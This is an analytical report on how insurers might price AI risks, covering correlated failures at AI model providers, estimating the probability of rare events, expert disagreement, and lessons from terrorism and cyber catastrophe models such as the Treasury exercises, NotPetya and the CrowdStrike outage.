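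Martin Eling, an insurance economist at St. Gallen, makes a similar distinction in his paper "Understanding AI risk". According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the paper treats operational errors with clear causes and limited losses as manageable, and failures that hit many organisations at once as much harder to insure. Eling recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

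Leung and colleagues also say that a major provider failure would prove them wrong if it caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. They expect the first confirmation to come when insurers add sublimits for losses from a single provider or exclude such events altogether. That would be weaker evidence than they suggest, since insurers might add such terms out of caution even if the risk is small.

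### Provider diversity, fast rollback and different uses

PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry think warnings about unpriced AI exposure are exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new products. There are better reasons to doubt that a shared failure would hit half of an insurer's customers, and each can be tested against the 1,000-firm portfolio.

Provider diversity helps if failures at different providers are independent. Suppose the firms are split evenly among four providers, each with its own 0.4% annual chance of a failure that causes a loss at half of its customers. A failure at one of the providers now occurs about once every 63 years, but it brings only about 132 claims. TVaR falls from $4.07 billion to $1.44 billion and the premium from $418 million to $207 million. VaR rises from $180 million to about $1.36 billion because moderately bad years have become more common.

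Shared flaws remove much of this benefit. If a quarter of each provider's failure risk comes from weaknesses that all four models share, a shared failure with a 0.1% annual chance can hit half of all firms. TVaR is then $2.15 billion and the premium is $264 million. The measurements of shared errors suggest some overlap, but they don't show how large it is for failures that cause large claims.

Leung and colleagues add that a second provider helps only if the firm can actually switch to it, which an insurer can test. Tech Trenches' *Vendor Lock-In Is Measured in Time, Not Money*, a newsletter by a practitioner who runs AI search systems for dozens of clients, shows that the difficulty of switching depends on the component. A firm can replace a chat model by changing a connection and rerunning some tests, but to replace an embedding model, which turns documents into lists of numbers so that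 a computer can search them by meaning, it must reprocess every document. The writer estimated that this would take weeks across those clients. If a firm skips the reprocessing, the system still returns plausible-looking results without an error message, but they are meaningless.

Fast rollback can greatly limit losses when a fault is obvious. A provider that ships a bad update can restore the previous version within hours, and most customers may not have lost much by then. In the example, this would reduce the share of firms that suffer a loss. If rollback cut a firm's chance of a loss from 50% to 5%, the premium would fall to $133 million.

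Rollback cannot undo harm such as money sent to a fraudster or data that an AI agent has deleted. In some markets, losses may also spread before the provider can respond. In Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken*, the economist Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics warns that if financial institutions use similar models that react at machine speed, a manageable shock could become systemic before anybody has time to respond. A provider can also only roll back a fault that someone has noticed. Subtly wrong advice may go undetected for months, and the claims could arrive after the provider has retired the faulty version.

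Differences in use probably do the most to limit a shared failure. A model that starts inventing court rulings is a serious problem for law firms but hardly affects a bakery that uses it to write menus. Human review may also help. In the OECD data that Eling analysed, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Oversight may not have caused the difference, because the systems that firms supervise may differ in other ways from those they don't.

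But insurers don't choose their customers at random. Nearly all the clients of a specialist that sells AI cover to law firms use the models for similar work, so its chance of a hit could be far higher than in the wider economy. Human review also has less effect when firms hand more decisions to AI agents. Even at a 5% chance of a hit, the insurer's TVaR is $518 million, more than two and a half times the figure for independent losses.

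## Setting probabilities when there is little history

The AI examples so far use invented numbers, such as a 0.4% annual chance of a shared failure. A real insurer has to estimate that chance, but there have been no AI catastrophes to estimate it from.

Simulation handles chance within the model well, but it cannot resolve parameter uncertainty, which here is doubt about the 0.4% itself. Suppose the modeller thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.6%. The simulation can allow for this by drawing one of the two figures at the start of each path and then drawing whether the loss happens. The average over many paths is still $20 million, but the true expected loss is either $10 million or $30 million, and running more paths would not show which.

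### What three quiet years can prove

Suppose three years pass without a catastrophic AI failure. If the annual chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of three quiet years is (1 − p)³. Even at p = 50% this is 12.5%, so a quiet start is compatible with a very dangerous technology. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which three quiet years would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

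| Event-free years | 95% upper bound on the annual chance | Expected loss on the $5 billion guarantee at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $3.2 billion |
| 10 | 26% | $1.3 billion |
| 30 | 9.5% | $475 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | $148 million |
| 598 | 0.5% | $25 million |

The bound shows which probabilities the record rules out, but it is not a best estimate. Insuring more firms doesn't add evidence about a failure that would hit all of them together. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms for three years has 3,000 firm-years of evidence about ordinary errors, but only three years of evidence about a shared failure.

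When no event has happened yet, dividing the number of events by the number of years gives an estimate of zero, which is useless for setting a price. According to Goldman's history *Bayes’ Gift*, Arthur Bailey, an American actuary who worked on workers' compensation insurance, concluded that only a "suicidal" actuary would assign zero probability to events because they have not happened yet. Bailey's alternative was Bayesian statistics. The modeller starts with a prior, a probability curve for the annual chance of an event based on what is known before the data arrive, and then updates it. In the simplest version, the prior counts as a + b imaginary years, a of them with an event and b without. After n real years without an event, the estimate is a / (a + b + n).

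Two modellers can use this formula correctly and get very different estimates. The first claims no prior knowledge and treats every value of p from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to starting with one imaginary year with an event and one without. After three real years without an event, the estimate is 1/5, or 20%. The second thinks comparable industrial disasters happen about once in 200 years, and so starts with one event in 200 imaginary years. After the same three years, the estimate is 1/203, or 0.49%. The expected loss on the $5 billion guarantee is $1 billion for the first modeller and $24.6 million for the second.

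The first prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it starts from a 50% chance of disaster every year, which few people believe. It also depends on the unit of time. If the modeller treats every monthly probability as equally likely and counts 36 quiet months, the chance of an event in the next year rises from 20% to 24%. The second prior is more sensible, but its answer depends almost entirely on which disasters the modeller treats as comparable.

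Actuaries have used such methods successfully. In 1954, the chief executive of the Insurance Company of North America asked its chief actuary, Laurence Longley-Cook, how likely two passenger planes were to collide in midair, which had never happened. Using data on other airline accidents, Longley-Cook predicted zero to four collisions in ten years and advised the company to buy reinsurance. *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (2015), a statistics blog post, gets a similar answer from the first modeller's prior. Five years without a collision give an annual chance of 1/7, or 14.3%, with an upper limit of 39%, or about four collisions in ten years. Collisions in 1956 and 1960 killed 128 and 134 people. But people remember this forecast because it came true, and a disaster that happens about once in five years is much easier to forecast than one that happens once in 250.

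### Borrowing evidence

Credibility weighting combines an insurer's own record with broader experience. American actuaries adopted the formula in 1918:

new rate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × prior rate, where Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the amount of the insurer's own data, and K is larger when that data is noisier. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 firm-years of ordinary AI errors with a claim rate of 1%, the rate for similar professional mistakes is 2%, and K is 500. Then Z, the weight on the insurer's own data, is two thirds, and the new rate is 1.33%. For a shared failure, the second modeller uses the same formula with n = 3 and K = 200, so Z is only 1.5%. Credibility weighting therefore works well for pricing separate errors at single firms, but for catastrophes it leaves the prior almost unchanged.

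Near misses, which caused no loss but could have caused a large one, can supplement a short loss history. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet tried to land on a San Francisco taxiway where four fully loaded planes were waiting, and climbed away when it was 30 metres above the ground. It was five seconds from a collision, but insurers' loss records don't include it. *Reimagining history* (2017), a report by Lloyd's and RMS, recommends systematically examining how such events could have turned out worse, especially for new risks with little data. An RMS article with the same title, also from 2017, applies the idea to software. The WannaCry ransomware might have cost the world about ten times as much if it had spread before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. An insurer of AI risks could similarly estimate what the sudden loss of access to two Anthropic models in 2026 would have cost if it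 had lasted longer.

Insurers can count near misses, but they have to guess the chance that each one would have become a disaster. That guess is the weak point of estimates based on near misses. If AI produces four near misses a year and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $5 billion loss, the annual chance of such a loss is about 0.4%. If each has a 1-in-100 chance, it is about 4%.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers pool records of AI incidents and near misses in a standard format, together with private claims data. It bases the proposal on the Closed Claims Project in American anaesthesia, which used malpractice claims to develop safety measures and so helped to reduce premiums. Anaesthetists had plenty of claims to study, so the project is a better precedent for ordinary AI errors than for catastrophes.

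Analogues are losses from other risks that resemble the new one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses cyber claims to identify the components of a loss and reports on software breakdowns to identify the ways systems fail. It checks the size of losses against these records but does not use them to estimate how often losses happen. This seems right, because a leak of customer records costs a firm similar amounts whether a hacker or an AI agent caused it, but the rate at which hackers get in is a poor guide to how often an agent will make a mistake.

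### Building the number from parts

To estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, engineers split it into steps. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards, with AND and OR gates to show which combinations of failures would cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and follows each way it could develop. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to AI and recommends using them together.

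In an example event tree for a faulty update, a provider ships 20 updates a year, and 2% of them contain a serious fault that testing misses. A tenth of those faults go unnoticed for a week, and a tenth of the unnoticed ones cause losses at many firms. The annual rate of these shared failures is 20 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.4%. The provider can measure the first number exactly and may have data on the second. Halving any of the four numbers halves the risk, so precautions help most where a number is easiest to reduce.

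Errors in the steps multiply, however. If each of the four numbers is really twice as high, the rate is 6.4%, and if each is half as high, it is 0.025%. The steps may also depend on each other, since a fault subtle enough to pass testing is probably harder for customers to notice. If half of such faults go unnoticed instead of a tenth, the rate rises from 0.4% to 2%. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect these dependencies. A tree also includes only the routes to disaster that somebody drew, and AI has no equivalent of the physical limits that hurricane modellers use to work out which combinations are possible.

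### Asking experts

People have to estimate many of the numbers in a tree. Structured expert judgement is meant to make these estimates more reliable. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise them. Touzet and colleagues also recommend diverse panels and training in calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Training can reduce known biases, such as judging an accident more likely because a vivid one was recently in the news. But nobody can check whether an expert is well calibrated about events with a 0.1% annual chance, because too few of them occur.

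Experts may also disagree by more than any method can reconcile. Suppose half of a panel puts the annual chance of the $5 billion loss at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 4%:

| Figure used | Annual chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower group | 0.1% | $5 million |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.63% | $31.6 million |
| Arithmetic average | 2.05% | $102.5 million |
| Higher group | 4% | $200 million |

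If the guarantor thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic average is correct, because half of $5 million plus half of $200 million is $102.5 million. The geometric mean treats the answers as rough guesses at the same order of magnitude and gives less than a third as much.

The higher group accounts for $100 million of the $102.5 million. If the lower group cut its estimate tenfold, to 0.01%, the total would fall only to $100.25 million. If only a quarter of the panel belonged to the higher group, the total would fall to about $54 million. A guarantor should therefore focus mostly on finding out why the higher group estimates 4%, and whether the panel's membership reflects expertise or just who was invited.

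Waiting settles the dispute very slowly. Three years without a loss reduce the expected annual loss from $102.5 million to about $97 million, and ten reduce it only to $83 million, because a decade without a loss is likely even if the annual probability is 4%. A loss in the first year would raise the expected annual loss to about $195 million, but by then the guarantor would owe $5 billion.

### A doubt that pooling cannot remove

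For a single guarantee over one year, only the average probability affects the expected loss and the chance of paying. With many policies, disagreement about the probability also makes the total riskier. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) gives an example in which an insurer covers two independent risks, and one expert puts the chance of a loss on each at 10% while another puts it at 30%. The insurer expects 0.4 losses, the same as if both experts said 20%, but the disagreement raises the chance of two losses from 4% to 5% and the variance of the total from 0.32 to 0.34.

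The effect is much larger in a big portfolio. For n policies that each have the same uncertain chance p of a claim:

variance of the number of claims = n × (average of p(1 − p)) + n² × (variance of p)

The first term is ordinary chance, which becomes small relative to expected claims as n grows. The second grows with the square of n, as the expected total would if squared, so pooling cannot shrink it in proportion. Suppose an insurer offers $10 billion of AI cover in total and expects to pay $100 million a year. It can divide the cover among few firms or many. The table compares a known 1% chance per firm with one that is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%:

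| Firms | Limit per firm | Standard deviation if the chance is known | Standard deviation if it is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 million | $99 million | $111 million |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $51 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $50 million |

A wrong estimate of the probability of loss affects every policy at once, even if no two firms suffer a loss from the same event. An insurer that covered 10,000 firms and assumed a 1% annual probability would charge about $102 million under the earlier pricing rule. If the true probability were 1.5%, it would pay about $150 million a year in claims until it noticed the error.

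Competition makes this worse because customers tend to choose the cheapest insurer, which is likely to be the one that most underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Hogarth and Kunreuther give it as one reason to charge more when probabilities are unclear. Reinsurers cannot fully avoid the problem either, because many insurers may have copied the same wrong estimate.

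### When old data mislead

The calculations above assume that the danger is the same every year. If the use of AI doubles every year and the danger rises in proportion, three quiet years provide only as much evidence as 1.75 years at the current level of use (1 + ½ + ¼). The upper bound on the latest year's probability is then 82% instead of 63%.

Eling's study found annual growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% in four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, according to Homeland Security News Wire. He warns against reading these figures as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect wider adoption, more reporting and changes in what the databases cover. If the risk did grow at those rates, a 0.4% annual probability would rise to between 1.5% and 4.5% after five years. An insurer selling one-year policies could raise its price as it learned more, but a government that had promised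 to pay for ten years could not.

The nature of the risk may also change. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that AI can find and exploit software flaws faster than organisations can repair them, leaving insurers less time to price a risk before it causes losses. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing, meaning emails that trick people into giving away passwords. If the first 100 attacks fail, the attacker learns from them, so a modeller who treats attack 101 as another identical trial will underestimate its chance of success. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus about the most capable systems to the pace of change. Change could also lower the risk, since a better AI model might remove the error behind most past claims.

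*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests basing prices on recent test results and records of how clients use AI, and adding a charge for accumulation. This would keep estimates of ordinary errors up to date, but the insurer would still have to estimate the probability of accumulated losses to set that charge.

### The argument that nobody can price the tail

Some insurers think the search for that probability is a mistake. The reinsurer Gen Re made the case in August 2026, building on the economist Frank Knight. In 1921 Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes, as the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* explains, and used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for anyone to assign probabilities. The argument has five steps:

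1. To set a price for a promise, an insurer needs the probability of having to pay.
2. A probability has to come from a record of similar events.
3. The largest AI events, such as the failure of a foundation model that many systems depend on, have not happened at scale, so there is no record.
4. Any figure that a model gives for such an event therefore comes from an assumption.
5. Insurers should therefore deal with these events through the policy wording, by capping or excluding them, and not through the price.

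Gen Re illustrates the argument with an example adapted from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which uses two urns. The first holds 20 marbles, one of them amber, so a bet on drawing amber has a 1-in-20 chance of winning and a fair price. The second also holds 20 marbles, but frosted glass hides their colours. Gen Re argues that nobody can price the same bet on the second urn.

Actuaries in the Bayesian tradition reject the second step. Longley-Cook had no record of midair collisions but still gave a useful answer from related accidents. Goldman describes how Émile Borel and the actuary Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a degree of belief, revealed by the odds at which a person will bet. There is also a reply to the urn example. A bettor who tosses a fair coin to choose between amber and blue will win half the time, whatever the frosted urn contains, so one bet on it does have a known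 probability. The reply is logically sound but of little comfort to an insurer, which cannot toss a coin to decide whether to cover the disaster or bet on it and always takes the same side.

Risk modellers disagree mostly about the move from the fourth step to the fifth. Touzet and colleagues accept that numbers for AI risk always involve judgement, and warn against trusting a figure because it looks precise. They argue that rough estimates with stated ranges still let people compare dangers, find the step where a precaution would help most, and revise their estimates when evidence arrives. An assumption need not be arbitrary, since some of its parts can be measured, as in the event tree for a faulty update.

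In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes beyond Knight's, because nobody can list the disasters that frontier AI might cause, and probabilities can only be assigned to events that have been identified. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. The authors propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters while underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each, and that the two groups repeat the exercise over time. In their mathematical model, this process identifies disasters that nobody had imagined and gives better estimates than the historical record alone.

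American terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating losses from an imagined disaster. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind direction. The exercise did not cover the probability of such an attack, which is harder to estimate than the losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, supports the case for imagining possible disasters in advance. It finds that insurers have priced catastrophes competently when they recognised the danger but were unsure of its size, and have failed badly when they had not thought of it at all.

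Gen Re's advice about caps is sound even if its argument about probability goes too far. It describes an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and $150 million of annual premiums. If an attacker hid a flaw in an AI coding assistant used by 4,000 of these clients, the insurer could owe $8 billion. A limit of $100,000 per policy for such events would reduce that to $400 million, and Gen Re stresses that the insurer can calculate this bound without any probability. But the insurer is still selling $400 million of cover, and charging nothing for it would mean treating the event as impossible. The panel's two estimates show what the cap achieves:

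| Cover for the event | Most the insurer pays | Expected annual cost at 0.1% | Expected annual cost at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy limits | $8 billion | $8 million | $320 million |
| $100,000 per policy | $400 million | $0.4 million | $16 million |

At full limits, the higher estimate puts the cost at more than twice the insurer's total premiums. With the cap, the cost is about a tenth of premiums, so the insurer could charge for the worse case and survive being wrong. The clients would have to bear the other $7.6 billion. Gen Re, as a reinsurer, benefits when insurers limit the losses they pass on.

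### How much more insurers charge for doubt

Hogarth and Kunreuther studied what insurers do when a probability is ambiguous, meaning that data are scarce or experts disagree. They sent short scenarios to members of the Casualty Actuarial Society and got usable answers from 469. In one scenario, a computer manufacturer wanted to know what to charge for a warranty on a component that cost $100 to repair. Some actuaries read that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown. Others read that the same figure was the best estimate, but that experts disagreed and the actuaries should not be confident in it. The breakdowns were either independent or caused by a shared flaw that would make every computer fail together.

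| Breakdowns | Probability | Average ratio of expected loss to price | Implied price per $100 of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Known | 0.85 | $118 |
| Independent | Ambiguous | 0.56 | $179 |
| All together | Known | 0.60 | $167 |
| All together | Ambiguous | 0.36 | $278 |

Actuaries also added proportionally more when the chance of a breakdown was smaller. Six refused to offer cover, and five of them faced both an ambiguous probability and a shared flaw, as they would with a shared AI failure.

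The standard economic theory of choice under risk does not predict the extra charge in the last row. If either all the computers fail or none do, only the average probability should matter, as with the single $5 billion guarantee. The actuaries' notes suggest that many of them started from the expected loss and added a margin chosen by feel. One wrote that he wanted a "20% hedge". They may have had good reasons that the theory leaves out, such as the winner's curse, the fear of bankruptcy and the need to defend a price to colleagues if it proves too low.

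Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found smaller surcharges for ambiguity in a later experiment, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* They asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for 1,000 homes against floods, hurricanes or fires, with a $100,000 claim for each damaged home. Premiums were lowest when two modelling firms agreed on a 1% annual chance. For a one-year contract, premiums were on average 25% higher than when the firms agreed if both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher if one said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

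Part of this surcharge may not be a response to ambiguity. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that averaged the two figures would charge 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a surcharge, but their manuscript gives the average expected loss as $1,125 per home, and 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. Hogarth and Kunreuther avoided the problem by giving both groups the same best estimate, which makes their result more convincing. Both experiments used hypothetical contracts, so participants could not lose money by charging too little.

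The surcharges in both experiments are tiny compared with the disagreement among experts about AI. A guarantor that trusted the lower group of experts and charged 2.8 times its expected loss would collect about $14 million a year for the $5 billion guarantee. If the higher group were right, the guarantor's expected loss would be $200 million a year.

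## Simulation models for cyber, terrorism and AI losses

Insurers already simulate terrorist attacks and large cyber events, which are catastrophes caused by people or software. Neither has produced enough large losses to base a price on, and attackers, unlike hurricanes, can react to precautions. How well these models have worked is probably the best guide to whether insurers could build one for AI.

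### Terrorism: damage without odds

A terrorism model starts with a weapon at a particular address. Engineers know how a blast weakens with distance, so once the modeller has chosen the bomb and the location, the rest of the calculation works much as it does in a hurricane model.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), a form that insurers must complete, gives damage percentages for an explosion equal to 10 tons of TNT. Buildings within 100 metres are a total loss. Those between 100 and 300 metres lose half their value, and those between 300 and 500 metres lose a quarter, plus a small amount for fire. An insurer with one $200 million building in each ring would lose $350 million before fire damage and deductibles.

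Two modellers who assume the same bomb and address should estimate similar losses, but they have no comparable way to agree on how often the attack happens. Terrorists choose their targets and may switch to another if guards appear at the first. The insurer's expected loss is $350,000 a year if the annual chance of this attack is 1 in 1,000, and $35,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The blast calculation doesn't help modellers choose between these probabilities.

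The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but must use other methods for terrorism because there have been so few losses. It estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, excluding captives (insurers that firms own to cover themselves). The United States had no attack on the scale of September 11 in those 23 years. By the calculation used earlier for quiet years, that rules out only annual chances of such an attack above about 12%, so nobody can show from this record whether $64.1 billion was too much or too little.

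Treasury avoids the problem by not asking insurers for a frequency. The federal government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers, and every year Treasury invents a new attack and asks them what it would cost. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists seize a cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. The blast hits eleven data centres and an electricity substation. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider across the country. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, another after three days and the last after seven.

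Each insurer works out its total loss and then splits it by who would pay. These are the totals for Ashburn and for the previous year's exercise, an attack in Newark, New Jersey:

| Who pays | Newark | Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $863 million | $4,994 million |
| Reinsurers, within those deductibles | $302 million | $3,523 million |
| Federal government | $281 million | $4,846 million |
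| Insurers, above their deductibles | $62 million | $639 million |
| Reinsurers, above those deductibles | $9 million | $578 million |
| Total | $1,517 million | $14,580 million |

About $12.9 billion of the Ashburn total comes from cyber losses. Insurers therefore expect a week of disruption at one cloud provider to cost them about eight times as much as the explosion and the deaths and injuries it causes.

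The Ashburn total may combine losses from different events, however, because Treasury told each insurer to pick the cloud provider whose failure would cause its own portfolio the largest loss. That is a good way to test one insurer, but if half of them chose one provider and half chose another, the sum is larger than the loss from either failure. Treasury also lowered the total by telling insurers to leave out legal liability, fines and ransom payments, and by excusing small insurers from answering.

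Treasury also chooses the weapon, and that choice can affect the loss more than any other. Its report cites estimates by the modelling firm RMS that the worst nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack could cost as much as $625 billion, more than 40 times the Ashburn total.

### How cyber models build a catalogue

The cloud provider in the Ashburn exercise is a single point of failure, meaning one supplier or piece of software whose breakdown stops many firms at once. Cyber models use these in place of coastlines. To build a catalogue, the modeller takes these steps:

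1. List the single points of failure, such as cloud providers, email services and operating systems.
2. Describe the ways each could fail, and give each way an annual rate and a range of severities.
3. Work out which insured firms depend on the failed supplier.
4. Estimate each firm's loss from its revenue, its industry and the length of the disruption.
5. Apply deductibles, limits and waiting periods, and repeat for thousands of simulated years.

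The modelling firm CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter published a catalogue of this kind with 23 scenarios, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Carrier Management reported that the most likely scenario was widespread data theft from a major email provider.

For the 2026 report, Treasury simulated three attacks 10,000 times each in a commercial cyber model. It didn't have every policy's details, so it built artificial portfolios from insurers' totals and filled in the missing details from the model's database of firms. The results cover different groups of insurers, so the rows show the shape of each loss curve but can't be used to rank the attacks.

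| Attack | Insurers | Average annual loss | 1-in-20-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider | 23 small | $20.5 million | $51.6 million | over $1.7 billion |
| Mass cancellation of the certificates that prove websites are genuine | 13 larger | $117.8 million | $0 | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware worm in an operating system | 61 of all sizes | $238.9 million | $0 | $49.2 billion |

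The worm causes no loss at the 1-in-50-year level, so at most 2% of simulated years include a worm loss, and those years must cost at least $12 billion on average. The loss is $3.3 billion at the 1-in-100-year level and 15 times that at the 1-in-1,000-year level. Between those levels, the loss grows by a larger factor than its probability shrinks, as in a power law with no finite mean. Only the policy limits, which total $1.84 trillion, cap the loss.

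These curves look like hurricane curves, but the annual rates behind them come largely from judgement. Treasury likens its third scenario to the 2017 WannaCry worm, which infected about 300,000 computers and cost insurers about $60 million, roughly 1/55 of the model's 1-in-100-year loss.

### How far apart the estimates are

Guy Carpenter compared the three longest-established cyber models, from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS, by running them against its own database of 1.8 million policies, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*.

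| Estimate | Covers | 1 in 50 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCube and Guy Carpenter, 2019 | United States | – | $14.6 billion | over $16 billion |
| Range across three models, 2023 | World | $5.5–24.4 billion | – | $15.6–33.4 billion |
| Guy Carpenter, a year later | World | – | – | up to $46 billion |

The last figure, from Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*, was 38% higher than the year before.

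The models' estimates are closer for a 200-year loss than for a 50-year one, possibly because the models differ mostly in how often large losses occur. Suppose two models each include a worm that causes a $25 billion loss, with an annual chance of 1% in one and 3% in the other, and otherwise only small events. The 200-year loss is $25 billion in both models. The 50-year loss is also $25 billion in the model with the 3% chance, but small in the other. The average annual loss from the worm differs by a factor of three, so similar 200-year losses would be little evidence that the models imply similar prices.

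Singh (2024) reported that Guy Carpenter traced the differences mainly to how the models treat a firm's revenue and industry. All three vendors had changed their models since the 2023 comparison, and their results were not necessarily converging.

Estimated losses have also fallen a great deal relative to premiums. The 2019 study used a hypothetical portfolio of $2.6 billion. That figure must be premiums, because the study's 1-in-100-year loss was about 5.6 times as large, and a portfolio cannot lose more than its limits. Guy Carpenter (2025) put American claims in a 1-in-100 year at 174% of premiums. Insurers raised prices sharply between the two studies, which probably explains part of the fall, but hardly all of it.

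Reinsurance prices don't follow the models closely either. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* cites modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re in which a single malware event could cost insurers as much as annual global cyber premiums. It also reports that cyber reinsurance prices fell 32% at the January 2026 renewal, the steepest drop on record, mostly because reinsurers had capital to spare.

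### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The NotPetya attack gives a partial check on the 1-in-200-year estimates in the table above. This destructive malware spread around the world in June 2017, starting from a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Guy Carpenter wrote in 2025 that a $9.9 billion American catastrophe loss would be 2.5 to 3 times NotPetya's insured cost in 2025 terms, which implies $3.3 billion to $4 billion for NotPetya. The estimates in the table are about 4 to 14 times the top of that range.

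Guy Carpenter called the $9.9 billion loss "reasonably possible" because individual insurers had suffered losses that large relative to their premiums. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an insurer with a few badly hit clients can lose more than its premiums in a year when the rest of the market does well.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and closing businesses. It was an accident, so it resembles a bad update to an AI model more closely than NotPetya does. Within about two weeks, several firms had published estimates:

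| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | Insured loss | $300 million–$1 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured loss, standalone cyber policies | $400 million–$1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured loss, Fortune 500 without Microsoft | $540 million–$1.08 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Insured loss | $1 billion–$3 billion |
| Parametrix | Economic loss, Fortune 500 | $5.4 billion |

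Three of the four estimates of insured losses overlap well, but Guidewire's range starts at $1 billion, where Guy Carpenter's ends. The top of Guidewire's range was ten times the bottom of Guy Carpenter's, even though the modellers were estimating losses from an event that had already happened and had a known cause.

Parametrix estimated that insurers would pay only 10% to 20% of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage (Gorelick, 2024; Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). Policy terms explain much of the gap. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) cites waiting periods, typically 4 to 12 hours, before cover for lost business begins. A firm that was down for ten hours under a policy with an eight-hour wait could claim for only two of them.

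CyberCube rated the CrowdStrike outage as a loss that its model expects every two to six years. It also thought the outage could be the largest insured loss in the 20-year history of policies written explicitly for cyber, though NotPetya may have been larger overall if much of its cost fell on other kinds of policy. At CyberCube's rate, a market of today's size would have had between three and ten such events in 20 years. The market was much smaller for most of that time, so the record neither refutes nor supports that rate. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* cited industry sources who said the financial effect had been negligible. The outage tested the low end of the loss curve, but insurers hold most of their capital for losses at the high end.

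### Building an AI model part by part

A catastrophe model needs a hazard, an exposure list, vulnerability curves and financial terms. Among AI losses, outages come closest to having all four, because the Ashburn exercise can be adapted with little change. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 firms for lost business, and 600 of them depend on one AI provider and would each lose $100,000 of profit a day without it. The policies have a 12-hour waiting period, so the insurer would pay nothing for a ten-hour outage. If the provider recovers on the Ashburn timetable, a quarter of the 600 firms can claim for 6 hours, a quarter for 24, a quarter for 60 and a quarter for 156. The average is 61.5 hours, so the insurer pays about $256,000 per firm, or $154 million in total.

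The insurer could get most of these inputs by asking its clients. The $100,000 is the hardest to estimate, because staff may be able to work without the AI for a few days. The insurer would also need the annual rate of a week-long outage, which it could start to estimate from records of shorter ones.

Wrong output is much harder to model. To simulate the hazard, an insurer would need a list of faults with a rate and a severity for each. Leung and colleagues noted that AI model failures have no obvious scale of severity, and the list would go out of date whenever a developer replaced its model.

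To estimate exposure, the insurer would need to know which model each client uses and for what. Some clients will not know, because they buy software that has another company's model built into it. Cyber modellers have the same difficulty with suppliers of suppliers, but a client usually notices when its cloud provider stops working.

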